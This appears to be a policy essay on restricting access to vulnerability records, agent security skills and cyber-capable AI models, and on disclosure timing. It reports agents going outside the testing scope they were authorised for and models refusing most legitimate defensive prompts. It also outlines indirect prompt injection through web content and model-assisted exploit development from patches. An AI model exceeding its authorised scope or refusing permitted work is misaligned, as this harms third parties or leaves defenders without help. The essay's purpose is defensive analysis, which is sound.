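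Open-weight models can now benefit in the same way. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. If a victim opened a web page, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer. Mozilla has long published fixes before they reach users, but far fewer people could turn them into an attack for $1,000 before August 2026.

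A confidential report about an unpatched flaw can therefore become more dangerous while it sits in an archive. If the invoice firm's model couldn't turn an old report into an exploit last year, the firm still can't assume that an attacker with a stolen copy would fail now.

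## Choosing who may use the data, the skill and the model

The invoice firm can still restrict its old report because only a few people have copies, but nobody can restrict the WooYun archive. For material between these extremes, five parties can limit access: the owner of the records, the site that hosts them, the marketplace that lists a skill, the company that provides the model, and the organisation that runs the agent. Each can check different things, and few check uplift.

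### The owner of the records

An owner usually knows more about the records than anyone else. The invoice firm can tell which reports describe flaws it never fixed, which details are already public, and which colleagues need the records. It can also restrict access before anyone outside has a copy, when restrictions are most effective. An attacker without access has to find the flaws unaided or steal the records.

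Sharing more widely raises the risk of a leak. If each of N people with a copy has an independent chance p of leaking it within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 percent, this probability is about 10 percent for 10 people, 53 percent for 75, and almost 100 percent for 1,000.

The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the records on a server and answering queries instead of handing out the file. An agent could connect through MCP. Outflank notes that people often prefer skills to MCP servers except where users have to log in, as they would here. Suppose a private archive holds 5,000 records and the server returns three per query. Copying everything would take at least 1,667 queries. With a limit of 50 a day, that would take more than a month, and the logs would show the unusual activity. Users can still keep whatever the server returns, so this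 protects a large archive better than it protects one dangerous report.

Secrecy makes research harder to check, and Kaniewski and colleagues couldn't rerun most of the retrieval studies they found because too much was missing. Sometimes the owner can remove the sensitive parts and publish the rest. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) released the contents of 67,453 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, after redacting 387 values that looked like passwords or keys. The owner of a vulnerability corpus should also remove the names of sites that may still have the flaws it describes.

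Security firms already keep some of their skills private. Trail of Bits has a public collection and an internal one with more than 20 plug-ins for particular classes of flaw, according to its chief executive, Guido, in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*. Outflank contributes to SpecterOps's public collection but planned a private marketplace for plug-ins tied to its commercial tools. The motive may be commercial, but keeping the material private still puts it out of attackers' reach. Guido reports that on some projects Trail of Bits went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the private skills, because the firm was also changing its tools and working methods while the models improved.

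### Code and dataset hosts

GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permitted dual-use security content after a month of public discussion. GitHub still forbids using the platform in direct support of unlawful attacks, for example to deliver malware or control infected machines. This rule covers the use of a repository as part of an attack, even though a repository's contents could also help someone prepare one. GitHub therefore has no grounds to act when an attacker downloads the WooYun plug-in and runs it on their own computer.

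If content is abused very widely, GitHub may restrict it, usually by requiring people to log in. It keeps the restrictions temporary where it can, lets owners appeal, and doesn't try to remove every copy. It also recommends, but doesn't require, that owners add a disclaimer and a contact address for complaints. These rules burden researchers very little and barely affect an attacker who wants to read a public corpus.

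A dataset host can be stricter by gating a dataset. On Hugging Face, for example, an owner can make users log in and share their contact details before they download the files, and can approve each request by hand. Automatic approval does little more than record the details users give, and an attacker can give a false name. Manual approval lets the owner ask for an employer or a research plan, but it takes the owner's time, and students or independent researchers may have few credentials to offer. Once someone has downloaded the files, the host can't see how they are used.

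### Licences and "authorised use only"

The main Trail of Bits skill collection is licensed under CC-BY-SA-4.0, according to *Trail of Bits Skills Marketplace*, a listing on ethereum.org. This licence lets anyone copy and adapt the skills, even commercially, if they credit the source and share any adaptations on the same terms. It doesn't restrict what people use the skills for.

A licence that forbids attacks would give an owner grounds to complain about a company that sold the skill to criminals, or to ask a host to take down a copy. The licence wouldn't deter someone already planning to break into computers, since that is a more serious offence than breaching a licence. It might most affect legitimate testers whose lawyers can't tell whether an authorised break-in counts as an attack.

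Unlike a licence, a notice inside a skill can affect the model's behaviour, because the model reads it. The WooYun plug-in's line about written authorisation might lead an agent to ask for the scope of a test or to stay within it. This would be valuable, since most people with an agent in the trial by Yu and colleagues went outside the authorised scope. An assessor could test the line's effect by running the skill with and without it and counting how often the agent goes out of scope. But the model can't check whether the user has permission, and an attacker can delete the line.

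The same promise is easier to enforce when someone makes it to a model provider. OpenAI allows members of its access programme to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. The company knows who made the promise and can close the account of anyone who breaks it.

### How curated marketplaces review skills

A marketplace can review a skill before listing it. According to *Curated Skills Marketplace*, Trail of Bits set up its curated collection to keep its own staff from installing unreviewed plug-ins. People had found published skills with backdoors and malicious hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Staff review all the code in the collection. The WooYun plug-in passed this review, so Trail of Bits presumably considers it safe to install, but it may still be harmful if an attacker used it.

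SpecterOps's collection is more openly about offensive work, including software for controlling machines after a break-in. In August 2026 it had 79 skills in 26 families of plug-ins. Hopper (2026) explains in *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft* that each active plug-in needs an accountable maintainer and that someone who understands the field must review any text drafted with a model. SpecterOps checks proposed changes for problems such as exposed passwords, broken references and packaged programs of unknown origin.

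SpecterOps also reviews skills for "both utility and risk". Under this review, an offensive skill should be detailed enough to be useful and should explain its prerequisites, limits and proper use. Hopper gives no test for when a skill would help attackers too much, but SpecterOps handles sensitive details of particular vulnerabilities through private channels. It is sensible to restrict these details rather than general methods, because attackers can often get the methods elsewhere, while only a few people may know about an undisclosed flaw.

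Review takes contributors' time, and an author whose skill is rejected can still publish it elsewhere. Review can also help attackers by weeding out bad skills. Xue and colleagues found that public skills vary a lot in quality, so a reliable collection saves everyone, including criminals, the work of sorting them.

### One skill and three ratings

Large marketplaces can't have experts read everything, so they rely on automatic scanners. The marketplace skills.sh shows results from the companies Gen, Snyk and Socket. On May 8, 2026, all three assessed the same skill within two minutes. The skill helps an agent research known vulnerabilities and look for public proofs of concept. Gen passed it, and the other two gave warnings.

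The skill tells the agent to read web pages that anyone could have written, so someone could hide instructions there for the agent to follow, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *pentest-cve-vulnerability-research-helper* (2026) lists this risk, along with the risk that badly handled input could run unwanted commands, but still rates the skill "SAFE", whereas Snyk's *pentest-cve-vulnerability-research-helper* (2026) gives a medium risk for the web content alone. Both describe a danger to the person who installs the skill.

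Socket's *pentest-cve-vulnerability-research-helper* (2026) found no strong evidence of malware or credential theft, but called the skill's capability itself high risk because it supports offensive research and checking exploits. This assessment comes closer to addressing third-party harm, but it doesn't measure uplift, because Socket doesn't compare the skill with what an attacker could find by searching the same public sites.

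Gen Agent Trust Hub passed the original WooYun skill in February 2026 because it contained only documents and no code that would run on the user's machine. The documents include sample attacks, but Gen described these as material for manual study. Later that month, Gen also passed the version named wooyun-legacy, though it noted that the skill requests command-line access and deals with outside websites. Snyk rated that version a critical risk on the same day.

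In March, Socket assessed the Trail of Bits version and warned that an agent might use its guidance against unintended targets. Socket advised restricting distribution of the SQL injection file, although it gave the file only a low-level alert. Restricting that file would probably achieve little because the methods are public.

Gen did fail another skill, which told the agent to find exploit scripts on the internet, adapt them and run them. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *cve-testing* (2026) rates it high risk because unvetted scripts could compromise the user's system. If the skill's author replaced them with carefully checked scripts, the skill would be safer to install but also more useful to an attacker. A skill can therefore earn a better safety rating while posing a greater risk to third parties.

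Scanners have good reason to focus on protecting the person who installs a skill. Koc and colleagues cite an audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills that found 341 malicious ones, some of which stole passwords. But scanners often disagree even about which skills threaten the installer. Koc and colleagues compared three: VirusTotal, which combines about seventy antivirus engines and other reputation services; a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code and text; and SkillSpector, NVIDIA's tool for assessing what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. All three flagged only 468 of the 67,453 skills, and a single scanner accounted for 81.9 percent of the flagged ones.

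Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners do different jobs. Of the 206 skills ClawHub labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. SkillSpector had, however, flagged 75.3 percent of the 25,504 skills labelled suspicious. A language model assigned these labels after seeing the scanners' results, so they are not proof. *Context Matters* (2026) likewise treats scanner results on skills as alerts, because no reliable collection of known malicious skills exists to test them against. A marketplace that blocked every skill labelled suspicious or malicious would lose 38 percent of the ClawHub skills and still have no estimate of what the rest could do for an attacker.

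### Limiting access to the model

Model providers can check who their customers are and monitor what they do afterwards. OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It expected many capable models to become widely available soon, some with downloadable weights, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

In August, OpenAI divided access to its models into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and removes the filters that screen requests before they reach GPT-5.6 Sol or other general models. Daybreak Red also provides models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuse less often.

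OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber with requests for advanced work, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests with the filters and 2.0 percent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Removing the filters therefore makes almost no difference for this sort of request, and the important decision is who gets the Red model. The test measured whether the models would respond, not how well they did the work. In the standard version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

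Applicants have to verify their identity, attest to their intended use and accept monitoring. Individual members have needed a hardware security key since September 1. Members can't resell their access or pass it on to customers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so anyone can use it, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A skill may therefore do little for a Fable user, because the safeguards block the task, but much more for a Mythos user.

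Security professionals apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divided into three tiers in October. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
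| Red Team | Authorised break-ins, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Testing power grids, aircraft systems or transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team access can offer a recent CVE credit or a professional accreditation. A smaller firm without either can show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Red Team organisations must also attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, control their own devices and run background checks. Some of these rules exist because an attacker who can't pass the review might try to steal the account of someone who has.

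Anthropic by default requires Mythos users to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, though some customers are exempt, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A provider can also withdraw access, which the publisher of a skill can't do. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a week after their release, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. Defenders lost Mythos 5 too, and Anthropic later restored it for a group of American organisations with the government's approval.

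These programmes restrict exploitation more tightly than the search for flaws. Anthropic lets people use its general models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but the model can do little to check who owns the code. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a plug-in that scans code from within Claude Code, uses the user's existing Claude access and works on any repository the user can download. It gives steps for reproducing each flaw, and for a web flaw like the missing ownership check, those steps may be most of what an attacker needs.

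### What verification costs defenders

Many defenders were running into frequent refusals before OpenAI introduced its August tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A refusal may delay a verified professional by only a few days. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked in Claude Code, applying for access and getting approval for dual-use work a few days later.

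In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a team building security software complained that Claude Opus 4.8 was refusing most of the team's prompts. Anthropic told the team to apply to the programme through Cursor, which didn't yet offer a way to do so. Anthropic has since added an application route for outside platforms that support the programme.

Some legitimate researchers still can't get the access they need. An independent researcher can apply only for the Defense tier, even if their work is writing exploits. Testing firms need a separate approval before they can use their access for clients, although client work may be all they do. Anthropic also considers the laws an organisation operates under and the risk that someone could divert the model or compel access to it. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies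 or police. An honest applicant can therefore fail to get access because of their employer's country or customers.

Even a fairly accurate review turns away more legitimate applicants than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants are attackers, and the review rejects 90 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. It rejects 18 attackers and 49 legitimate applicants, and approves two attackers. Rejecting 49 legitimate applicants to stop 18 attackers may be acceptable for a model that can take over a corporate network, but not for a checklist on SQL injection. The two approved attackers are a reason to keep monitoring users after approval.

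### The organisation running the agent

An organisation that runs its own agents knows more than the model provider does about which systems it has permission to test, which skills its staff have installed and what the agent did on the network. Trail of Bits gives its staff a list of approved tools, a collection of reviewed plug-ins, and isolated environments to run agents in. It also cuts off the agents' web access during work for sensitive clients. This protects the clients' code, but an agent without web access can't look up a new advisory.

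OpenAI similarly advises Daybreak members to run agents away from production systems and the open internet, specify which systems and actions are authorised, and review actions that go beyond those limits. Anthropic advises organisations to treat access like any other special privilege and to give the highest tier only to the few people whose work the lower tiers still block.

These measures don't stop an attacker who runs an agent on their own machine, but they make it harder for an employee to misuse a private corpus and for an intruder to take over the organisation's agents. Tighter limits on outgoing traffic might have slowed the September 2026 campaign that an attacker ran from a victim's cloud account, though the attacker would still have had the playbooks.

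### Whether restriction is worth it

Restricting text is arguably futile. Anyone can copy a skill, and GitHub doesn't try to erase every copy even after serious abuse. A group without a copy could have a model write a playbook, as Wang and colleagues did for less than $1,000 in subscriptions. Attackers can then run it on an open-weight model, where no provider checks their identity or reads their prompts.

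This argument is convincing for the WooYun plug-in. The records have been circulating for years, and the plug-in's testing methods were not new to Claude. Requiring a login now would inconvenience defenders and delay an attacker by only a few minutes. A marketplace can do even less to restrict access than a host can. skills.sh counted only 106 installs of the version it lists, and people can get the same files directly from the repository.

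Copying is a much weaker argument against restricting material that isn't public yet, because somebody has to leak it first and the owner can influence how likely that is. The argument about regeneration is also limited, because a model can write another procedure for checking ownership but can't reconstruct which of the invoice firm's pages has an unpatched flaw or what a testing firm found at a client last month. The case for restricting private and recent records therefore holds even if every general skill is freely available.

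Extra steps, such as registration, can deter some attackers even when the material is public. A registration form will hardly slow a state team, but someone idly looking for a way to break into a shop's website may give up. There is little evidence on how many attackers are this casual. In RAND's trial, refusals took up participants' time without necessarily stopping them, but study participants have a reason to persist.

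Logging works only for people who use a hosted service, but some serious attackers do. Google could describe APT45's prompts, presumably because it could see traces of the group's activity. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model avoids the provider's logs, but that model is on average several months behind in ability. The gap may be larger for an attacker who needs the most difficult exploits.

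Restricting closed models also makes it more important to consider who may use skills. If attackers have to use weaker open-weight models, they benefit from anything that improves them, including playbooks like EvoHunt's. So a publisher can't assume that a skill is harmless because access to the best models requires a review. SpecterOps gives its skills to everyone, while its own researchers had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber through OpenAI. This is reasonable if the skills add little for people with open-weight models, but someone would have to test that.

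### Matching controls to the material

The controls should depend on how much more an attacker could do with the material than with the alternatives in the last column. Some of the material becomes safer to share once the flaws it describes are patched everywhere.

| Material | Who should get it | Proportionate controls | What an attacker could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General testing methods and lessons from old flaws | Anyone | A check for malicious code and hidden instructions; a named maintainer | The model's own knowledge or a web search |
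| Public records of past flaws | Anyone | Removal of passwords, personal data and the names of sites that may still be vulnerable | Existing copies |
| Audit playbooks and skills for finding flaws | Anyone, unless tests show a large uplift | Uplift tests on several models, including open-weight ones | A playbook written by a model |
| Skills with reliable exploits that aren't public | Verified testers | Manual approval, individual accounts and download logs | Public exploits, or a model that can write its own |
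| Private reports on flaws that are now fixed | Staff and named partners | A server with query limits and logs; no training of models that outsiders can use | Similar public cases, if any exist |
| Details of unpatched flaws | People who need them to confirm or fix the flaw | Permission for each person and an isolated agent | An independent search, or theft |
| Closed models with reduced cyber safeguards | Verified defenders and authorised testers | Identity checks, secure logins, monitoring and the power to withdraw access | An open-weight model that is some months behind |

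## Deciding what to publish and when

A private report can be made public once the invoice firm has fixed its flaw and its customers have installed the update. Other auditors could then learn from it as another example of a missing ownership check. Security researchers have a procedure for disclosing flaws, but they designed it for one flaw at a time, and a corpus may hold a thousand at different stages of the process.

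### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher outside the invoice firm finds the missing check. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which are fairly typical, the disclosure would run like this:

1. *Confirm the flaw.* A human researcher checks that one customer really can fetch another's invoice.
2. *Tell the maintainer.* The researcher sends a private report, with a suggested patch if possible. Someone with dozens of findings first tries to agree with the maintainer on a manageable pace.
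3. *Escalate if nobody answers.* After 15 days of silence, the researcher asks an outside coordinator for help.
4. *Wait for a fix.* The maintainer has 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the limit is seven days, with a possible seven more.
5. *Publish.* The researcher makes the flaw public when the deadline passes or a patch comes out, whichever is first, but usually waits 30 days after the patch before giving full technical details.

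VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, called an earlier version of the last rule contradictory because it committed Anthropic both to publishing details as soon as a patch came out and to waiting. Anthropic probably means that it will publish an outline first and the technical details later.

These deadlines are much shorter than the old ones and apply to reports from January 1, 2027, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Three days before that announcement, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software, announced cuts to its own deadlines, which Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure*.

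| Policy | Time to fix before disclosure | Extra wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, since November 13, 2026 | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 30 days |

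Project Zero now schedules the release of a flaw's details by counting only from the day of the report, which gives users more time to update after an early fix and less after a late one. If a maintainer fixes a flaw on day 20, the details come out on day 90, instead of day 50 under the old rule. If the fix takes until day 85, users have five days to install it, instead of 30. From 2028, users will have only ten days even when the fix comes on day 20.

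### Why the deadlines are shrinking

A 90-day deadline assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Suppose that attackers have a chance q of finding it independently in any month. Over m months of secrecy, the chance that they find it is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If q, the monthly chance that someone else finds the flaw, is 2 percent, three months of secrecy carry a risk of about 6 percent. If q is 20 percent, the risk is 49 percent, and cutting the wait to one month lowers it to 20 percent. These values of q are only illustrations, because Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no rate. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which also suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common.

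Project Zero dropped the extra wait for a different reason, which is that language models can quickly work out a flaw from its patch. Silvanovich therefore treats the time from patch to exploit as roughly zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model of attackers. Experiments by Pu and colleagues and by Wijayadi and colleagues support this assumption for strong models and many kinds of flaw. Withholding the details still hinders attackers with weaker models, which may be why Anthropic kept a 30-day wait.

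Shorter deadlines help only if maintainers can meet them. By November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) listed 57 closed reports from that year. Maintainers had closed 19 of them within 30 days, 36 within 60 and 54 within 90. If they had worked at the same speed under a 30-day deadline, 38 of the 57 would have become public before the fix. Maintainers are probably slower than these figures suggest, because 44 newer reports were still open and six had passed the deadline without a fix. Five of those six concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

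Open-source maintainers have a large backlog of vulnerabilities to patch. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. That share was up from 6 percent in May and should keep rising, since many of the reports were recent.

The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that cutting the disclosure deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also expected to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and warned that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages. Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues more broadly in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI shouldn't override a process built on people and trust.

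Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a major one. That is true, but the expected harm also depends on what the flaw lets them do. Anthropic allows an extra 15 days for lesser flaws, which lets a busy maintainer deal with the worst ones first.

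### How fast attackers and users move

Figures on the speed of exploitation vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. But of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers had exploited only 39 percent within a month of publication:

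| First known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

VulnCheck counts a flaw when the first evidence of exploitation appears, however old the flaw is. Rapid7's figure probably covers mainly newly disclosed flaws, which would make it much higher. The last row of the table matters most for a corpus because it shows that attackers are still starting to use flaws that have been public for years, so an old record isn't necessarily harmless.

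It is unclear how much AI has sped up real attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent, about its 2024 level. The number exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200, even though new CVEs grew by 45 percent in six months. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI has been "real but modest" so far. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes AI as measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in 8 percent of the incidents it tracked. Investigators can't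 always tell whether an attacker used AI, however.

Users were already patching too slowly. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 to 43 days. The organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent a year earlier (CyberScoop). The data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine), so this year's models can't be the cause. Moody's found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

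These medians give a rough idea of what a 30-day wait achieves. If half of the remaining users patch every 43 days, the share still exposed after d days is

2^(−d/43).

After 30 days, 62 percent of users still haven't installed the patch, or 79 percent using Moody's median of 87 days. The wait therefore protects only the 21 to 38 percent of users who patch fastest, and only from attackers who can't develop an exploit from the patch.

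### Why rules for one flaw fit a corpus poorly

The publisher of a vulnerability corpus has to decide record by record what to release and when. A disclosure deadline starts when a maintainer receives a report of a specific flaw, so no single deadline covers the whole corpus, which may combine flaws that maintainers fixed in 2019 with one reported last week. The labels also go out of date as maintainers release patches or withdraw faulty ones.

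Records can also reveal more together than separately. If a corpus contains 30 missing ownership checks from one vendor's products, a reader will suspect that there are more. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) describes a team that condensed hundreds of past CVEs and fixes into hints about what each bug looked like. The team asked a model whether each fix was complete and whether the developers had applied it everywhere else, and it found three exploitable flaws within an hour. This is one team's account, without a comparison, but it shows how records of fixed flaws can lead to unfixed ones. When a pattern affects many projects, Anthropic aims to notify every affected party before publishing. Few corpus publishers would think to do this when every record is marked "patched".

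Some records name victims. A report about an online shop might name the shop and show a customer's order. Publishing it could embarrass a company that behaved well, expose the customer again, and point attackers to a site whose owners have made a security mistake before.

Agent traces are harder to review than records because they contain whatever the agent came across. Using its playbook, GLM-5.1 reported an estimated 204 real flaws in the EvoHunt test besides the ones it was supposed to find. A trace from an audit of a long-patched flaw may contain the only written account of a zero-day. It may also contain passwords, internal addresses or a working exploit found after many failed attempts.

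### Full release, delay, redaction, vetting or withholding

The publisher can treat each part of the material differently:

| Option | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Details that are already public | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay | Flaws with a fix on the way | Attackers may find the flaw first |
| Redaction | Names, passwords and working exploits | What remains may still identify the target |
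| Release to vetted users | Traces and rare exploits | Leaks, slow approvals and fewer independent checks |
| Withholding | Unpatched flaws and clients' confidential data | Defenders learn nothing from it |

Replacing each company's name with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the text, is weak redaction. A hash can't be reversed, but an attacker can hash a list of a million company names and look for matches. Random labels avoid this if the publisher keeps the list matching labels to names private. The publisher should also remove distinctive details, since "a film site's ¥2,588 subscription" may identify the site as well as its name would.

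Hashes work well for long, unpredictable text. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company hashes each full report and posts the hash in a public ledger. Before the maintainer knows about the flaw, readers see only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has sent the report, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then hash the published report to check that Anthropic hasn't changed it. The report contains only a hash of the proof of concept, so Anthropic can prove that it had one without releasing it.

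Project Zero reveals more at the start. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and the product and gives the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Users can then ask the vendor about the fix, while attackers learn which product to search. Knowing only that a product had a flaw was a weak hint when Willis announced this policy in 2025, but it is more useful to an attacker who can have a hundred agents search for the flaw.

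Whoever sets a disclosure schedule also has to keep to it. Garrity found that Anthropic had let more than 150 findings pass their deadlines without publishing them, and that its ledger hadn't grown since it launched. The ledger now has 7,349 entries, up from 1,611, but in November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious reports were still overdue and gave the maintainers 30 more days.

Wang and colleagues published the benchmark materials and scoring records for EvoHunt, and advised reviewing playbooks, traces and reproduction scripts before release so that they don't add operational exploit details to what is already public. The paper also lists the 28 confirmed flaws that EvoHunt found. Nine were only "accepted" or "fixing" at the time, and for these the paper gives the severity, the type of flaw and part of an identifier, but not the project. That seems a sensible amount to reveal, because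 an attacker can do little with "denial of service, severity 7.5" without knowing which project has the flaw.

### The argument over publishing exploits

Supporters of publishing say it forces vendors to act. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosing a flaw made the vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But the study was about disclosing flaws, and a vendor might respond just as quickly to a description alone as to one published with an exploit.

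Defenders also use exploits directly. According to Peterson's *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026), VulnCheck's researchers run exploits against their own targets and write detection rules from the results. An administrator can use an exploit to check whether a patch worked.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. They report that full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but didn't change the total volume of attacks. The timing matters because early attacks arrive before most users have patched.

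Both studies predate language models. Newer figures suggest that many serious attackers don't wait for public exploits. Of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups used, about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, and researchers first identified 56 percent because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days (VulnCheck). But about two-thirds did have a public or commercial exploit, and these figures can't show how many attackers relied on it.

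Much published exploit code is useless. VulnCheck reviewed more than 17,800 proofs of concept and write-ups between January and mid-August 2026, and it most often rejected GitHub repositories because they contained no exploit code. AI-written fakes have also become common for well-known flaws. A collection of tested exploits would therefore give attackers something they can't easily find by searching GitHub. Testing the exploits in a collection may help attackers more than adding another thousand untested scripts.

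Publishing ordinary records of flaws that AI found doesn't seem unusually dangerous so far. Garrity traced 1,061 of these flaws and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Attackers may still exploit more of them later.

A compromise is to publish a test that only shows whether a system is vulnerable. For a memory error, an input that crashes the program may be enough. Testing for the missing ownership check requires carrying out the attack, so the publisher can only wait until most users have updated, or describe the test in a way that requires two accounts belonging to the tester.

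### Which laws apply

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers, not on people who publish research. From September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about the flaws they fix, though in justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to update. If the invoice firm sells its software in the EU and someone's corpus leads to an attack on it, the 24-hour deadline starts when the firm learns of the attack.

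China's vulnerability disclosure rules, in force since September 2021, restrict publishers. The maker of a product must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish the flaw before a patch is available unless they have agreed this with the maker and told the authorities. They also may not publish details of flaws in systems that network operators are using, release tools made for harmful exploitation, or give undisclosed flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. A new site like WooYun, which published reports on named companies' live sites, would probably break several of these rules. A publisher outside China that accepts records from contributors in China could put those contributors in legal danger.

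Export controls can make a private release harder than a public one. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls, covers some technology for developing intrusion software. It exempts "vulnerability disclosure", meaning communication with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix, and American and EU rules contain the same exemption. The arrangement and these rules also generally exempt information that is already public. Reporting a flaw to a foreign maintainer therefore doesn't need a licence, and publishing a corpus for everyone usually doesn't either. Sending unpublished exploit techniques to a vetted customer abroad might need one, because the customer isn't fixing the flaws. A publisher who chooses vetted release should get legal advice before approving the first foreign applicant.

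### A worked release decision

In an invented example, a security-testing firm has 1,000 records of flaws in billing software, including the invoice application. Maintainers have patched 940 of the flaws, 40 are unpatched, and the status of the other 20 is unknown. The firm also has an audit skill based on the records and traces of an agent auditing the same products. Its clients have agreed to publication if the firm removes their names.

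| Part | Decision now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 940 patched records | Publish after checking each one, without names or unpublished exploits | Add harmless tests once most users have updated |
| 40 unpatched records | Withhold and report each flaw privately | Publish each after its own fix or deadline |
| 20 records of unknown status | Withhold and test | Treat as patched or unpatched |
| Audit skill | Publish if it doesn't lead agents to the 40 flaws | Otherwise wait for the fixes |
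| Test traces | Withhold, but publish the scores | Offer reviewed traces to vetted researchers |

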